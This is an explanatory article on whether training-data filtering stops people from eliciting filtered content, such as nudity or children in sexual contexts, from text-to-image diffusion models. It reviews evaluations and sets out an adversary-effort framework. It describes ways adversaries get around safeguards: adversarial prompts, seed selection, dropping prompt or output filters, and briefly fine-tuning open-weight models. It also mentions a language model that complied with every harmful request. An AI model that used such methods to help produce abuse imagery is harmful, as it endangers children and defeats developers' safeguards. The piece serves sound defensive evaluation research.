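# How robust data filtering is against eliciting filtered content from text-to-image diffusion models

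## What is data filtering, and what would make it robust?

A text-to-image diffusion model is a program that turns random noise into an image, step by step, guided by a written description called a prompt. Developers train these models on very large collections of captioned images, many of them from the web, which usually include material that a developer does not want the model to be able to produce. Data filtering removes those images and their captions before training. A model should have trouble drawing something that none of its training images showed. How much trouble a persistent user would have getting such an image is harder to say, and depends partly on how these models put a picture together.

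### From noise to picture

Training uses images paired with captions. The training software adds a known amount of random noise to an image, and a neural network estimates that noise from the noisy image, the noise level and the caption. In the notation of *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), the estimate is ε_θ(x_t, t, c), where x_t is the noisy image, t the noise level and c the caption in numerical form. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖², the squared gap between the true noise ε and the estimate. The caption helps the network tell the image from the noise. For example, if noise covers half the picture and the caption mentions a bicycle, a faint curve is probably a wheel. After many millions of pairs, the parameters hold much information about which shapes and textures go with which words.

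To produce an image, the software starts from pure noise, uses the network to estimate what to remove, removes a little, and repeats, feeding in the prompt at every step. The Microsoft model that *Lens* (2026) describes takes 20 steps by default. The result depends on the starting noise as well as the prompt, so the same prompt gives a different image each time the noise is fresh. If one query, meaning one prompt sent to the model and one image returned, doesn't produce the content a user wants, the next query may.

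A text-to-image latent diffusion model has three parts. The text encoder turns the prompt into numbers. The autoencoder compresses an image into a small grid of numbers and can expand a grid back into an image. The denoising network removes noise from the compressed grid. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the compression to reduce the computing needed, because the most powerful diffusion models of the time worked directly on pixels and often took hundreds of processor-days to train. In Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of models built on this design, the grid has an eighth of the image's height and width and four numbers per cell, according to *LGTM* (2026). This reduces a 512-by-512-pixel colour image from about 786,000 numbers to about 16,000.

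Developers usually train only the denoising network on the filtered data. They take the text encoder and the autoencoder ready-made and freeze them, so their parameters don't change during training. Earlier, Rombach and colleagues trained their text encoder jointly with the denoising network, but Stable Diffusion uses a frozen encoder from CLIP, an earlier model that links pictures with text. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes the frozen encoder as typical of this class of models. The Microsoft team kept both parts frozen while it trained on 800 million pairs, and Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, froze the text encoder in their controlled experiments on unsafe training images.

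The developer's filter therefore doesn't apply to the data used to train the text encoder. The Microsoft model was trained only on English captions, but its encoder's outside training lets it handle prompts in Chinese and French. Similarly, the encoder in a filtered model can give the denoising network a good numerical description of something that was absent from the network's own training data. Whether the network can use that description has to be tested experimentally.

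### What the filter removes

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) removed images of children from training data and measured what the resulting models could still produce. Their paper, *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, defines a concept as a yes-or-no property together with a function that assigns True or False to every image, according to whether the image shows something with that property. "Bicycle" and "wearing glasses" are both concepts. To filter a set of concepts, the developer deletes every image-caption pair whose image shows at least one of them.

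The filtered concept is what the developer removes from the data, while the unwanted concept is what the developer wants the model to be unable to produce. The two may or may not be the same. Creţu and colleagues point out that the meaning of "data filtering" varies in both policy documents and research papers. Sometimes it means removing the unwanted concept itself, and sometimes it means removing one component of it.

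Even for a simple concept like bicycles, a developer has to decide what to filter out, such as whether a cartoon bicycle counts, or a single wheel at the edge of a street scene. Creţu and colleagues defined "child" as anyone under 18, and they included paintings, digital art and pictures that show only part of the body. Finding the concept by labelling billions of images by hand is extremely expensive, so in practice developers use an automatic detector, and any examples it misses stay in the training set.

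Most of the cleaning that developers do is meant to improve data quality. The Microsoft team put its images through nine steps, and only one, a classifier for "not safe for work" content, was meant to remove objectionable subjects. The others dealt with problems such as broken files, blur, watermarks, bad exposure and near-duplicates. Quality filtering is very common, Creţu and colleagues note, but it cannot stop a model from producing a particular concept.

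In 2022, OpenAI gave a reason for filtering data before training when it explained how it had removed violent and sexual images from the training data of its image generator DALL·E 2. It set its classifiers to remove too much rather than too little because, it said, teaching a model something new later is much easier than making it forget.

### Safeguards that come later

Every other measure a developer can take comes after the model has trained on the material. Friedrich and colleagues call these measures reactive because they leave the training data as it is. A prompt filter checks the user's text and blocks some requests. An output filter withholds the finished image if a classifier flags it. Other methods steer the denoising steps away from certain content while the image is forming. Concept erasure changes the trained model's parameters, usually through additional training, so that it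 no longer produces a given concept.

*Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that prompt and output filters leave the model's internal knowledge unchanged. Anyone who gets past the filters, or runs the model without them, can use all of that knowledge.

Concept erasure is the more serious alternative to data filtering. *AEGIS* (2026) argues that erasure can remove a concept from the model itself, without outside detectors, whereas a developer who wants to filter the data of an existing model has to retrain it from scratch. Even the Microsoft model, which its makers present as cheap to train, took 192,000 hours of processor time. But it is disputed whether erasure actually removes concepts. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) distinguishes a model that has lost its knowledge of a concept from one that keeps the knowledge but avoids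 the concept, and cites earlier work in which supposedly erased concepts came back. Data filtering avoids this doubt, at least for images that the detector catches, because the denoising network was never trained on them. There are still doubts about the images the detector misses and about what the model can assemble from the images that remain.

In practice, developers combine these measures. The model card for Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-dev*, an image generator that anyone can download, lists filtering of the training data, then several rounds of further training to suppress certain concepts, then filters on prompts and outputs. When a commercial model like this fails to produce something, an outsider cannot tell which measure was responsible, so most of the useful evidence about data filtering comes from models that researchers train themselves.

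### Composition

A model whose training images included bicycles on dry roads and snow on empty fields can often draw a bicycle in snow, even if no training image showed the two together. Researchers call this composition, or compositional generalisation. Image generators are useful largely because of this ability, since most prompts ask for an arrangement that no one has photographed.

It also undermines the most natural kind of filter. Suppose a developer wants a model that cannot draw a bicycle in snow. Deleting the pictures of bicycles in snow may achieve very little, because the model can still learn about bicycles and snow from other pictures. Deleting every picture of a bicycle is a stronger measure, but the model then loses bicycles in summer too. Deleting every picture of snow would also work, but the model would lose winter landscapes. The unwanted concept is the same in all three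 cases, but the filtered concept differs.

Child-safety organisations apply this reasoning to child sexual abuse material. Removing illegal images from a training set is necessary, but a model trained on both ordinary pictures of children and adult sexual content may be able to combine the two. *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), which the child-safety nonprofit Thorn wrote with the group All Tech Is Human and several companies, therefore recommends keeping depictions of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content. Thorn's progress update, *Safety by Design* (2025), repeated that removing the illegal material "isn't enough" and called on more companies to address composition.

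The 2024 text addresses the recommendation to developers of open-source models and calls for "best efforts", so it is softer than summaries tend to suggest. Under a broader principle in the same document, all developers should address the risk of having both kinds of material in their training data, but the principle does not specify how. *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a technology minister's written answer to the UK Parliament, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among the developers that signed up to the principles of earlier versions of the guidance, but signing up does not show what a company removed from its data. Thorn gave the separation measure the higher of its two grades for expected impact. That grade was a judgement, since according to Creţu and colleagues nobody had yet assessed whether filtering out children achieves its purpose. Thorn itself says that when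 and how models combine things they learned separately is an open research question.

To separate sexual content from children in the training data, a developer can filter out either one. Black Forest Labs filters out nude and pornographic material. Its *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) gives as one reason that having less of this material in the data makes it harder to combine lawful features into an unlawful image. Creţu and colleagues filtered out children instead. They found "child" the narrower and less ambiguous concept, and thought it hard to build an effective filter for sexual content when people disagree about what the term covers. Removing all images of people would cover both concepts, but it would leave a model far less general than any existing product.

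### Robustness as effort

Ideally, no prompt could get around a robust filter. Nobody can establish this, because no theory of these models is good enough to prove it, and testing it would require running every possible prompt with every possible starting noise. Creţu and colleagues therefore borrow an approach from cryptography and treat robustness as a game. An adversary, meaning a user who tries to obtain the unwanted concept, sends a prompt. The model returns an image, and a judge decides whether it shows what the adversary wanted. The adversary's probability of winning one round is the success rate per query, which determines how many queries the adversary should expect to need.

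We can learn little about the filter from that number unless we compare it with the result for the same model trained on the unfiltered data. A small or badly trained model fails to draw many things for reasons unrelated to filtering. Robustness, in this sense, is the extra effort that filtering imposes on an adversary. Creţu and colleagues trained pairs of filtered and unfiltered models with the same algorithm, initial parameters, data order and random noise. OpenAI had made a simpler comparison with GLIDE, a predecessor of DALL·E 2, training one copy on filtered data and one on unfiltered data with the same settings.

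The ratio alone can mislead, because the absolute number of queries also matters. Suppose a filter multiplies the number of queries by ten. If the unfiltered model took 3 queries, the filtered one takes 30, which adds only a few minutes because a suitable processor generates an image in seconds. If the unfiltered model took 300,000, the same ratio might put the goal out of practical reach. The judge's standard matters too, because a crude sketch of a bicycle and a convincing photograph of one are different targets. Law and ethics rule out running the test for child sexual abuse material, so Creţu and colleagues measured a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses.

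What counts as effort also depends on how the developer releases the model. Users can only query a closed-weight model through a service, and the company that runs the service can add filters, watch for abuse and close accounts. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and change them. Black Forest Labs, which releases open-weight models, acknowledges that others can run them without oversight or appropriate safeguards, and that a developer who discovers a problem after release cannot withdraw every copy. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) concludes in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* that checks before release cannot fully prevent misuse, particularly of open-weight models that people run on their own machines.

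For a closed-weight model, the number of queries is a fair measure of an adversary's effort, and a good filter should make it very large. An adversary can also train an open-weight model further, so Creţu and colleagues propose that putting the concept back should take about as much work as training a model from scratch. OpenAI's argument for filtering early seems weaker for open-weight models, because if a developer can easily teach a filtered model new things, so can anyone else who has the parameters. Black Forest Labs expects its safeguards to make such changes harder, but says that its evaluation could not directly measure this. The two kinds of release overlap somewhat, since some companies sell further training of their closed-weight models on images or text that the customer supplies.

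## What did image generators trained on filtered data still produce?

Developers have released several image generators trained on filtered data, with filters that range from removing all pictures of people to removing only the most explicit pictures. Outsiders have tested some of these models and recorded what they still produced after each kind of filtering.

### OpenAI's filters

OpenAI applied the broadest of these filters to GLIDE, the predecessor of DALL·E 2. For public release, it trained a small version of the model on data from which it had tried to remove every picture of a person, along with violent images and some hate symbols (*GLIDE*, 2021).

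To find images of people, the researchers labelled several thousand random training images as showing a person or not. They ran three crops of each image through CLIP, averaged the outputs, and trained a simple classifier on them. Then they adjusted its cut-off until it missed fewer than 1% of the images with people. An early version missed some people who were poorly lit or partly hidden, and switching to a CLIP model that takes in finer detail fixed the failures they had seen. They found no misses in a final check of 1,024 new images.

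A sample of 1,024 images is a small check on a collection of several hundred million. If 3 of every 1,000 images in the collection had still shown people after filtering, a sample of that size would have included none of them about one time in twenty, even though hundreds of thousands of pictures of people would have remained in the training set.

Still, the filter seems to have worked. The researchers tried a set of adversarial prompts on the filtered model and never got a recognisable human. This may be partly because the model was weaker in general. It was also worse than an unfiltered model of the same size at drawing simple symbols that had not been filtered out, probably because it had less training data. But it could often produce realistic images, so its failure to produce people very likely means that its training data had few pictures of them.

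The researchers also used a public CLIP model, trained on unfiltered data, to guide the filtered model's image generation. This produced some face-like shapes and recognisable expressions. Guiding a different public image generator with the same CLIP model worked at least as well, so the information about faces probably came from CLIP.

For DALL·E 2, OpenAI filtered out only graphic violence and sexual content. It began with a written specification of each category and a few hundred examples each of images that did and didn't fit it, then improved its classifiers in rounds, choosing which images people should label next. To reduce false alarms, it set the cut-off low enough to flag nearly every real case, along with many harmless images, and had people label the flagged images. To find misses, it trained hundreds of versions of the classifier on different parts of the labelled data, noted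 which violent or sexual images they tended to get wrong, and searched the unlabelled collection for similar ones. The final filter removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images didn't break OpenAI's rules.

OpenAI tested this filter on its two GLIDE models. The filtered model "generally produced less explicit or graphic content" when asked for it, but OpenAI gave no figures, so the model may still have produced a good deal. The filter also made the model's output more biased towards men.

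According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), OpenAI relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images when it built DALL·E 3, and added narrower ones for subjects such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. This let it keep more training data, including more pictures of women. An early version of DALL·E 3 could still generate what OpenAI calls racy content, meaning images that could contain nudity or sexual content, and it occasionally produced suggestive images from innocent prompts.

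OpenAI responded with several measures, including changes to the training data, prompt filters and a new classifier for finished images. To train the classifier, OpenAI first labelled images by whether their prompts looked unsafe, but unsafe prompts could produce safe images, so many labels were wrong. It corrected them with a commercial image-moderation service. It also pasted patches of explicit images into harmless ones to teach the classifier to notice small offensive areas. With these and other changes, the detection rate on 64 difficult images rose from 1.6% to 78.1%.

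On a set of prompts designed to provoke unintended racy images, the launched system produced them at a rate of 0.7%. This rate reflects all of the system's safeguards together, not just the data filter.

### Stable Diffusion 2

Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 2 provides better evidence because anyone could download it, run it without external safeguards, and compare it with its predecessor. Stability AI trained version 1 on images from LAION-5B, a public collection of about five billion captioned web images, without filtering out explicit material. For version 2.0, released in November 2022, it filtered the images with a classifier that scores each one from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be explicit. The *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* gives the cut-off as 0.1 and describes it as conservative.

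A cut-off that low catches many harmless pictures. Within weeks, Stability AI acknowledged in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. The company loosened the filter and trained the model further to make version 2.1.

Some users also objected to the loss of explicit content. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, replied that no critic could explain why it would make sense to publish a model that included both explicit content and images of children. Thorn later put this composition argument into its guidance.

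Researchers soon tested whether the filter had worked. Their usual test is a set of 4,703 prompts that users had written for Stable Diffusion. The set came from a search for prompts connected with seven kinds of objectionable content, including violence and sexual material, but many of the prompts don't mention anything explicit. These prompts are more likely than most to produce objectionable images, so the results don't show how often users in general would get them. The results also don't show what a determined adversary could get.

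In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0 to generate one image each for 4,703 prompts, then ran a nudity detector on the images. It found exposed body parts in 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0, a drop from about one image in six to one in eleven.

Two other tests generated ten images per prompt and counted an image if either the nudity detector or a broader classifier of inappropriate content flagged it. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) reports one of these tests. Brack, Friedrich and colleagues report the other in *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (2023), for which they generated more than 1.5 million images with 11 models.

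| Test | Version 1.4 (unfiltered) | Version 2.0 (filtered) |
|---|---|---|
| Gandikota and colleagues: nudity, all prompts | 17% | 9% |
| *Safe Latent Diffusion*: flagged images, sexual prompts | 35% | 29% |
| *Safe Latent Diffusion*: flagged images, separate test of ethnic bias | 36% | 12% |
| Brack and colleagues: flagged images, sexual prompts | 29% | 23% |
| Brack and colleagues: worst of 25 sexual prompts | 87% | 86% |

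The size of the improvement depends heavily on the prompts and on what counts as a hit. On sexual prompts, both of the larger tests found a drop of six percentage points, but their results for version 1.4 also differ by six points, so the measurement is rough. Some flagged images are false alarms; *Safe Latent Diffusion* estimates about 5 in every 100 on sexual prompts.

The last row matters most for an adversary, who can find a prompt that works and keep using it. Brack and colleagues estimated that the worst prompt in a random group of 25 would yield flagged images 87% of the time on average with version 1.4 and 86% with version 2.0. Filtering lowered the average but barely changed the worst case. False alarms inflate a maximum like this one, though probably for both versions.

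Brack and colleagues concluded that filtering "only slightly reduces" such output. They preferred to train on unfiltered data and then steer the model away from unwanted content during image generation, since a model that has seen explicit content can recognise what to avoid. Steering reduced the rate for version 1.4 on sexual prompts from 29% to 5%, but anyone who has downloaded the model can leave the steering out. Friedrich and colleagues, who include three of the Brack paper's four authors, made this point in 2026 and called measures taken during training "the more durable ones" for open-weight models.

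### Capability and use

People's use of these models gives a very different picture. For *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) searched a large platform where users share image models and pictures made with them. Three search terms for explicit content returned 128 hits for Stable Diffusion 2, at least 179,345 for version 1, and more than 300,000 for SDXL, which Stability AI released in July 2023. The version 1 figure is an undercount because the platform stops counting at 100,000 per search.

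The filtered model still produced nudity half as often as its predecessor in tests, but it accounted for less than a thousandth as much explicit content in the search counts. The tests measured capability, meaning what the model produces when given a certain prompt, while the search counts measured use, which also depends on what else is available. Version 1 remained free to download, so users who wanted explicit images had no reason to choose a model that failed more often and drew people badly. Even a modest disadvantage can lead nearly everyone to choose a rival product.

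Version 2 was also unpopular for non-explicit uses. Kamachee and colleagues counted 186 user-modified versions of it tagged as explicit, against 37,075 for version 1, a gap of about 200 to 1. They report a ratio of explicit to other modified versions of 0.20 for version 2 and 0.49 for version 1. These figures imply about 930 modified versions without the tag for version 2 and about 76,000 for version 1, a gap of about 80 to 1. Most of the difference in explicit use therefore accompanies a difference in overall use. The ratio of explicit to other versions fell by a factor of only about two and a half, which is much closer to the results of the capability tests.

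The filter may also have caused some of version 2's general unpopularity by making its pictures of people worse. Kamachee and colleagues mention changes in the model's design and the community's preferences as other possible causes. Whatever the cause, the search counts don't measure how much effort someone with no alternative would need to get filtered content from version 2. If every developer filtered as Stability AI did in 2022, and the older models somehow disappeared, the capability figures would be the relevant evidence.

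### Seventeen open models

In the newest study, Friedrich and colleagues ran test prompts, nine-tenths of them adversarial, through 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026, and used a safety classifier to label the images. The share labeled unsafe rose by about 6 percentage points a year. Hateful and self-harm images increased fastest, while nudity stayed flat.

Newer models tended to produce more unsafe output, with a rank correlation of 0.58 between release date and unsafe output. A correlation of 1 would mean that every newer model did worse than every older one, so some newer models must be safer than some older ones.

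One explanation Friedrich and colleagues offer is that newer models follow prompts more closely and produce more realistic images. This applies to unsafe prompts too, and a classifier recognises the resulting images more easily. In their own experiments, further training on attractive and entirely safe images similarly raised the unsafe rate. They also point out that developers differ in what they try to prevent. A company that concentrates on illegal content may meet its own standard and still score badly on a test that includes weapons, disasters and cruelty to animals.

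For the flat line on nudity, they suggest that developers filter sexual material specifically and leave other categories comparatively alone. This is plausible. If growing skill pushes every category upwards, something must have been holding nudity down. It need not have been data filtering, however, since developers such as Black Forest Labs also suppress sexual content through further training after the main run. A flat line also means that nudity hasn't declined, whatever developers have been doing about it. (Friedrich is affiliated with Black Forest Labs, which also provided computing resources, so the team has a connection to one of the companies whose practices are in question.)

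### What developers disclose

Better disclosure would settle some of this. In 2022, OpenAI published the share of data that its filter removed, and Stability AI published the classifier and cut-off it used. A year later, OpenAI described the DALL·E 3 filter without giving a cut-off or the share removed. According to Kamachee and colleagues, the technical report on SDXL gave no details about explicit content in the model's training data. They infer from how people used SDXL that Stability AI had gone back to including explicit content.

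More recent practice seems no better. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) notes that makers of text-to-image models usually don't disclose details of their training data. Its researchers had to choose their own cut-off when they filtered a public image set for their experiments. They chose a score of 0.2, which kept over 90% of the images, and called it conservative. Stability AI had used the same word for 0.1. Two developers who both say they filtered conservatively may therefore have removed quite different amounts.

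Kamachee and colleagues checked the documentation for ten popular open-weight video generators, a related technology with the same problem. One technical report had a single sentence on filtering explicit training data. The researchers also wrote to all ten developers. Only the developers of a second model replied, saying by email that they had done some filtering but not specifying how. The researchers found no mention of filtering for the other eight models.

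At least two makers of image generators, Black Forest Labs and Microsoft, say they remove explicit images from their training data, but outsiders can't tell from these statements how many remained.

The same gap makes it hard to assess the child-safety pledges developers made when they signed up to Thorn's principles. A company that filtered out all pictures of children and one that lightly filtered sexual content could cite the same pledge, although their models would have very different abilities.

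### Why comparing released models is not enough

Even with full disclosure, the effect of a filter would be hard to isolate, because developers change other things at the same time. Between versions 1 and 2 of Stable Diffusion, Stability AI also replaced the text encoder, restricted the data to pictures with a high score for visual appeal, and trained the new model from scratch. *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* credits the new encoder with much better images. Users noticed several losses at once, including the ability to imitate particular artists. Fortune (2022) reported that only the loss of explicit content came from cleaning the data, and that the other losses came from how the tool encodes and receives data.

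The new encoder may have affected explicit content as well. Brack and colleagues tested 11 models, including MultiFusion, which combines the denoising network of the unfiltered version 1.4 with a different, more capable text encoder. On sexual prompts, MultiFusion's rate was 22%, compared with 29% for version 1.4 with its original encoder. Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has both filtered training data and a new encoder, also scored 22%. A change of encoder could therefore account for the entire drop the researchers measured between versions 1 and 2.

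## How is the number of queries an adversary needs estimated?

The tests of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0 measured how often a fixed set of prompts produced flagged images. Those rates help compare models, but they don't measure how many queries someone would need to get a particular image. Creţu and colleagues estimate that number for the models they trained by measuring how often the adversary wins a round of their game and converting that rate into queries.

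### The game

The adversary begins by settling on a strategy: a way of changing the model, a way of choosing prompts, and a way of choosing the starting noise. Any of these can be trivial. Someone who only sends prompts makes no change to the model, and someone who sends the same prompt every time has a very simple way of choosing one. A round then goes as follows:

1. The adversary changes the model, or leaves it alone.
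2. The adversary draws a prompt and a starting noise.
3. The model turns the prompt and the noise into an image.
4. A judge labels the image, and the adversary wins if the labels are the ones the adversary wanted.

An adversary using a closed-weight model usually controls only the prompt, and the service supplies fresh random noise. If the model's weights are open, the adversary controls every step before the images are judged.

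The judge can check several properties at once, such as the subject of the image and its realism. Adding a requirement either lowers the success rate per query, r, or leaves it unchanged. r therefore depends on the judge as well as the model and the strategy, and a researcher who changes any of these has to measure r again.

### Why nobody can check every prompt

Ideally, a developer would show that no strategy an adversary could use would ever elicit the filtered content. This can't be proved with current theory, and there are far too many possible prompts to test them all.

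Ten-word prompts from a vocabulary of 10,000 words already allow 10⁴⁰ combinations. A machine that made a billion images a second would need more than 10²³ years to try each prompt with one starting noise.

The ideal is also stricter than a developer needs. Some combination of prompt and noise may well produce the unwanted concept, but it does no harm if nobody would find it in a lifetime of trying. An adversary can't test every combination. Creţu and colleagues therefore require only that a given adversary should not succeed within a reasonable time. Whether the adversary succeeds in that time depends on how many queries they need.

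### From a success rate to a number of queries

If one query succeeds with probability r, it fails with probability 1 − r. If the queries are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next, all of the first n fail with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. The probability of at least one success is then

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

Q is the smallest n for which this reaches 0.95. Solving for n gives

Q = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r), rounded up to a whole number.

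Suppose r is 0.23, so 23% of queries succeed. After 11 queries, the chance that all have failed is 0.77¹¹, or 5.6%, which is slightly too high. After 12 it is 4.3%, so Q is 12. A Q of 12 is one of the values Creţu and colleagues report for a filtered model.

When the success rate r is small, Q is roughly 3 divided by r, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A success rate of 1 in 100 gives a Q of 299, and 1 in 1,000 gives 2,995. If filtering halves a small success rate, Q roughly doubles.

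The 95% standard estimates how many queries a fairly unlucky adversary would need. At a success rate of 23%, more than half of adversaries would succeed within 3 queries, and the average adversary would need 4.3. Raising the standard to 99% only increases the estimate to 18 queries.

Language model researchers use the same formula to estimate how many attempts it takes to get a model to reproduce a passage of its training data. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) checked the formula on 250 passages by having a model generate 1,000 continuations for each, and the results matched it.

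A single attempt can miss memorised text. The usual test of memorisation has the language model pick its most likely next word at every step, so it always gives the same result. This test did not reproduce one passage that the model produced 16.2% of the time with ordinary random sampling. At that rate, Q is 17.

Work on image safety often uses other measures. *Safe Latent Diffusion* and the Brack paper reported results for the worst prompt in 25. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the share of images that a classifier flags and the expected highest classifier score in a batch of 25 images. A batch of 25 is a poor measure of effort. By the formula above, the chance that it contains at least one success is 95% or more whenever Q is 25 or less, so it barely distinguishes a Q of 5 from a Q of 20. It also does little to distinguish a Q of 1,000 from a Q of a million,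 because a batch will usually contain no successes in either case.

### How large does Q need to be?

Creţu and colleagues turn queries into time. Let t₁ be the time it takes to change the model, t₂ the time it takes to generate and judge one image, and t_max the time for which the developer wants the defence to hold. The defence is good enough against a given adversary if

t₁ + t₂ × Q ≥ t_max.

Their example of a suitably long t_max is 20 years. If generating and judging one image takes 5 seconds, an adversary who leaves the model unchanged and needs 12 queries finishes in a minute. At that speed, Q would have to be about 126 million for the attack to take 20 years, which means a success rate below 1 in 42 million.

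The condition also favors the developer. An adversary with a hundred processors could run 20 years' worth of queries in about ten weeks. The condition has no separate term for time spent searching for a good prompt, which can be considerable when a program does the search.

For a closed-weight model, t₁ is usually zero, so everything depends on Q. Hayes and colleagues don't name a number of attempts that is acceptable in every case, because that depends on how sensitive the material is. They suggest making sure that an adversary would need more attempts than they can make, which a company could enforce by limiting how fast people can query the model.

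Such a limit makes the requirement on the filter much easier to meet. If a service allowed each user 100 images a day, a user could make about 730,000 in 20 years. The success rate would then have to be below about 1 in 240,000, rather than 1 in 42 million. This is still very demanding, and the limit works only if the company can tell its users apart. The limit makes no difference if Q is 12.

An adversary can query an open-weight model as it is or modify it first. According to Creţu and colleagues, existing ways of modifying a model take less than an hour on processors that anyone can rent cheaply. Suppose a filtered model has a Q of 100 million, but an hour of further training reduces Q to 12. The adversary then needs an hour and a minute in total, so the original Q is irrelevant. For open-weight models, t₁ itself therefore has to be close to t_max.

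### When some prompts work better than others

The formula requires queries to be independent and equally likely to succeed. Real prompts differ in how likely they are to succeed, and whether this matters depends on how the adversary chooses them.

Suppose, for example, that half of the adversary's prompts succeed 46% of the time and the other half never do. The average success rate is still 23%.

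| What the adversary does | Queries for a 95% chance of success |
|---|---|
| Draws a new prompt at random for each query | 12 |
| Knows a good prompt and keeps using it | 5 |
| Is stuck with a bad prompt | Never succeeds |
| Picks one prompt at random and never changes it | Never reaches 95% |

The formula applies if the adversary draws a new prompt for each query, because each query then has a 50% chance of using a good prompt, and so a 23% chance of success, regardless of earlier results. The adversary in the last row keeps the prompt it picks at the start, which has a 50% chance of being bad, so its overall chance of success can't exceed 50% however many queries it makes.

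The example is extreme, but milder variation has a similar effect. If success rates were spread evenly between 0% and 46%, an adversary who picked one prompt at random and kept it would need 43 queries instead of 12. Most adversaries would succeed quickly, but a few would pick a prompt that almost never works.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in language models' repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests. For any single problem or request, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The average across problems or requests usually fell much more slowly, because a few very hard cases remained. The exception was a model that complied with every harmful request within the permitted number of attempts, so no hard cases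 remained to slow the average's fall.

Prompts for image generators also vary widely in how often they produce flagged images. In the *Safe Latent Diffusion* tests, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced flagged images 39% of the time on average, but the worst prompt in a random group of 25 could be expected to do so 96% of the time. The formula gives a Q of 7 for the average rate, but someone who knew the worst prompt would need one query.

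Creţu and colleagues measured the success rate for an adversary who keeps changing prompts. In their largest test, they generated one image from each of 900 prompts. This design is right for that adversary, but it can't show how much the success rate varies between prompts. A result of 23% could mean that every prompt works 23% of the time, or that 23% of the prompts always work and the rest never do. In the second case, the adversary would need up to 12 queries for the first image and only one for each image after that. Q is the number of queries needed for the first success, so it can overstate the number needed for each later one.

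The number of queries also depends on the starting noise, which software generates from a number called a seed. The same prompt with the same seed gives the same image, so repeating a failed query exactly will fail again. Even with varied prompts, some seeds work better than others. In *Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds*, Li, Le and colleagues (2024) asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for pictures of exactly four objects and generated 480 images with each of five seeds. The best seed gave the right number 41.0% of the time and the worst 28.3%. Chance alone would produce differences this large about once in 8,000 such experiments.

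When Li and colleagues tested kinds of objects they hadn't used before, the best seed succeeded 38.3% of the time (a Q of 7) and the worst 17.5% (a Q of 16). A closed-weight service normally uses a new random seed for each query, so its users can ignore this difference. Someone running an open-weight model can choose the seed, so a success rate measured with random seeds may understate what that person could achieve.

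### Mistakes by the judge

The judge decides what counts as a success, so any mistakes that the judge makes carry over into Q. If the judge has a detection rate d and a false positive rate f, the measured success rate will be

d × r + f × (1 − r).

A judge that misses half of the successes roughly doubles Q when r is small. False positives are worse because they cap Q. *Safe Latent Diffusion* estimated that its classifiers wrongly flagged about 9% of images across all the categories it tested. With that judge, a model that never produced anything objectionable would still appear to have a success rate of 9% and a Q of 32, so the test could not show a higher Q however good the filter was.

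Creţu and colleagues used human raters instead. About five people rated each image on a seven-point scale, from "very confident" that it did not show a child wearing glasses to "very confident" that it did. A rating of at least "slightly confident" that it did counted as a success. The value r is the fraction of all ratings that were successes, so an image with three successes out of five ratings counts as three-fifths of a success.

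This is a sensible way to handle doubtful images, but an adversary judges images by a single standard. Suppose r is 23%. If 23% of the images convinced everyone and the rest convinced no one, any adversary would need 12 queries. If instead every image convinced the same lenient 23% of raters, a lenient adversary would need one query and a strict one would never be satisfied. The truth must lie between these extremes, but we can't tell where from the average alone.

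### Sampling error

Even with a perfect judge, researchers can only estimate r from a limited number of images. Creţu and colleagues generated 900 images in one of their tests that used only prompts or general further training, and 100 in each of the others. They chose these numbers by simulation to detect fairly small differences in raters' confidence without generating more images than necessary, not to estimate Q precisely.

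The table gives 95% confidence intervals for some hypothetical results. Across repeated experiments, 95% of such intervals would contain the true value. The intervals come from Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions, with each image counted as a success or a failure.

| Successes | Range for r | Range for Q |
|---|---|---|
| 207 of 900 | 20% to 26% | about 10 to 14 |
| 23 of 100 | 16% to 32% | 8 to 18 |
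| 1 of 100 | 0.2% to 5.4% | 54 to about 1,700 |

In the first two rows, the success rate is 23% and the best estimate of Q is 12. With 100 images, a difference between Q values of 12 and 9 could easily be due to chance. Comparisons between models can be somewhat more precise than these ranges suggest, because Creţu and colleagues reused the same prompts and starting noise across several tests. But each rater judged 12 images, so one unusually lenient rater could affect all 12 of those results.

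Q is hard to estimate precisely when successes are rare, as the last row shows. The precision of the estimate depends mainly on how many successes the researchers see, and hardly at all on how many images they generate. About 100 successes are enough to estimate a large Q to within roughly 20%. Getting that many takes about 10,000 images if Q is 300, and about 33 million if Q is a million.

Having people judge the images is expensive. The raters in the Creţu study earned $12 an hour and took an average of 14 minutes to rate 12 images. At five ratings per image, that is about $1.20 an image, or $40 million for 33 million images. An automatic judge would be cheaper but would need a false positive rate well below 3 in a million.

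### When nothing succeeds

Suppose a developer sends N queries and every one fails. The best estimate of r is then zero, which would make Q infinite, but the true success rate may be above zero and too low for N queries to reveal.

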